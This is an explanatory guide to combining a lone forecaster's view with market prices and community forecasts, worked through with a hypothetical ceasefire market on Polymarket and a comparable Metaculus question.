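When a forecaster in an online community disagrees with the market price, it helps to look first for the fact behind the disagreement. The forecaster may have read the contract's rules more carefully than most traders, or may know about a document that came out an hour ago. A reader can check the claim and see whether the price has moved since. If the fact has been in the news for a week, traders have probably taken it into account.

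When a forecaster has no new fact, the weight on their forecast should depend on their record. Someone who has beaten prices in a test with rules fixed in advance can deserve as much weight as a good community forecast, or more. Most people have no such record. If an unproven forecaster is typically off by 15 points and the price by 5, the formula gives the forecaster a tenth of the weight, so a 20-point disagreement should move the estimate two points from the price.

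More caution is necessary in markets where insiders may be trading, such as those on military strikes.

### A worked example

On 5 December, Polymarket traders are betting on whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by 31 December. The best bid is 40 cents and the best ask is 50, so the site displays 45%. Metaculus has a similar question with a deadline of 15 January, and its community forecast is 36%.

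Two forecasts are directly comparable only if they have the same deadline. If the chance of a signing is the same each day, a 36% chance over the 41 days to 15 January is equivalent to 1 − 0.64^(26/41), or about 25%, over the 26 days to 31 December. The two sites therefore differ by 20 percentage points rather than the apparent nine.

The event is less than a month away, which is a reason to rely more on the market price, but the ten-cent gap between bid and ask suggests the market is fairly thin. Giving the price two-thirds of the weight and the community forecast one-third produces an estimate of 38%. A plain average would give 35%, so the exact weights matter less than the decision to use both forecasts.

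A writer on Substack puts the chance at 15%, arguing that the two governments distrust each other. Traders already know that, and the writer has no scored record, so the reader gives this forecast a weight of one tenth, which lowers the estimate from 38% to 36%. If the writer instead linked to an official schedule, published that morning, showing that the negotiators would not meet again until 8 January, the reader should check the contract's rules and probably lower the estimate far below 36%.

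Someone who puts the probability at 36% could sell Yes at the bid of 40 cents and expect to gain four cents per contract, since Polymarket charges no fee on geopolitics. At 38%, the expected gain is two cents. Half the gain therefore depends on a rough guess about how much weight to give a stranger's forecast. Whoever posted the bid may also know more about the talks.
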